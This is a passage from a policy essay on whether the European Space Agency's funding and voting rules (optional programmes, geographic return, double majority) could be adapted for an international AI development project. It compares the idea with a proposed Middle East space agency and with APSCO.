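*The Regional Preference from a Space Law and Policy Perspective* (Froehlich and Tăiatu, 2020) proposed ESA as a model for a Middle East Space Agency. Israel and the United Arab Emirates had just signed a peace agreement that listed space as an area for cooperation. Many oil and gas producers in the region already require foreign companies to favour local workers and suppliers. The proposed agency would extend that preference to companies from all its members, so that countries would not each have to protect their own space industry.

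They thought optional programmes would give governments flexibility and geographic return would help new industries grow. But they did not calculate how much each country might pay, or ask whether its companies could do a matching share of the work, a problem an AI project would also face.

Their legal argument is also relevant to AI. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement requires its parties to treat each other's suppliers like their own in the purchases it covers. The EU is a party but ESA is not, so ESA can favour its own members' companies except when it buys on the EU's behalf. Petropoulos and colleagues want their AI institution to be an EU joint undertaking, so it might have less freedom to reserve contracts for its members' companies. A separate treaty organisation would have more freedom, but could take years to set up. The ESA Convention entered into force more than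 five years after governments signed it.

The Asia-Pacific Space Cooperation Organization (APSCO) has rules similar to ESA's. Its convention, in force since 2006, includes optional activities and makes geographic return the basis of industrial policy. Beischl (2016) judged that the members had not made full use of the opportunities to cooperate. This suggests that copying ESA's rules is not enough to reproduce its success. It doesn't show that the rules failed, since politics or small budgets could have had the same effect.

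### The case for borrowing ESA's model

Governments will disagree about which AI systems to build, perhaps more than they disagree about satellites. One might want a model for cyber defence that another would refuse to fund. Optional programmes would let each government pay for the systems it wanted without setting up a new organisation for each one, and the compulsory core would keep them all involved in safety.

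ESA's rules also let governments make a large commitment in steps. A state can pay for a first phase and see the results before voting on the next. The double majority protects both small and large payers. This arrangement has helped keep European governments paying for joint space projects for half a century, through several failures and quarrels.

A joint AI project could adopt these rules without geographic return. Computing time and model access are easier to divide than factory work, and the project could buy the best chips wherever they came from. Staff places and research programmes in several countries could give members some of the industrial experience they would otherwise lose.

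### The case against

ESA's members can safely ignore most optional programmes they don't join. If Spain builds an imaging satellite, Portugal loses little by having no vote. A powerful AI model is different because criminals could use stolen weights against any country, including one that opposed the project. Under variable geometry, where only the countries that join a programme control it, the governments keenest to build the model would make the decisions, and countries that stayed out would still be exposed to the danger.

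Voluntary funding may also be too unsteady for a project that has to keep growing. One large contributor could block the next phase or leave when costs rose. A government that only wanted access to a good model could buy that access from a company. Nearly 12,000 organisations already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Joining would make sense only if a government also wanted influence over how the model was built, or protection against losing access to it.

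The participants could meet part of the first objection by giving every member a vote on whether to train or release a dangerous model. ESA's Convention already allows something similar in committees below the Council, where states outside an optional programme may vote on it if all the participants agree. The AI project's founding treaty would have to guarantee the vote, because the participants might not offer it when they most wanted to go ahead.
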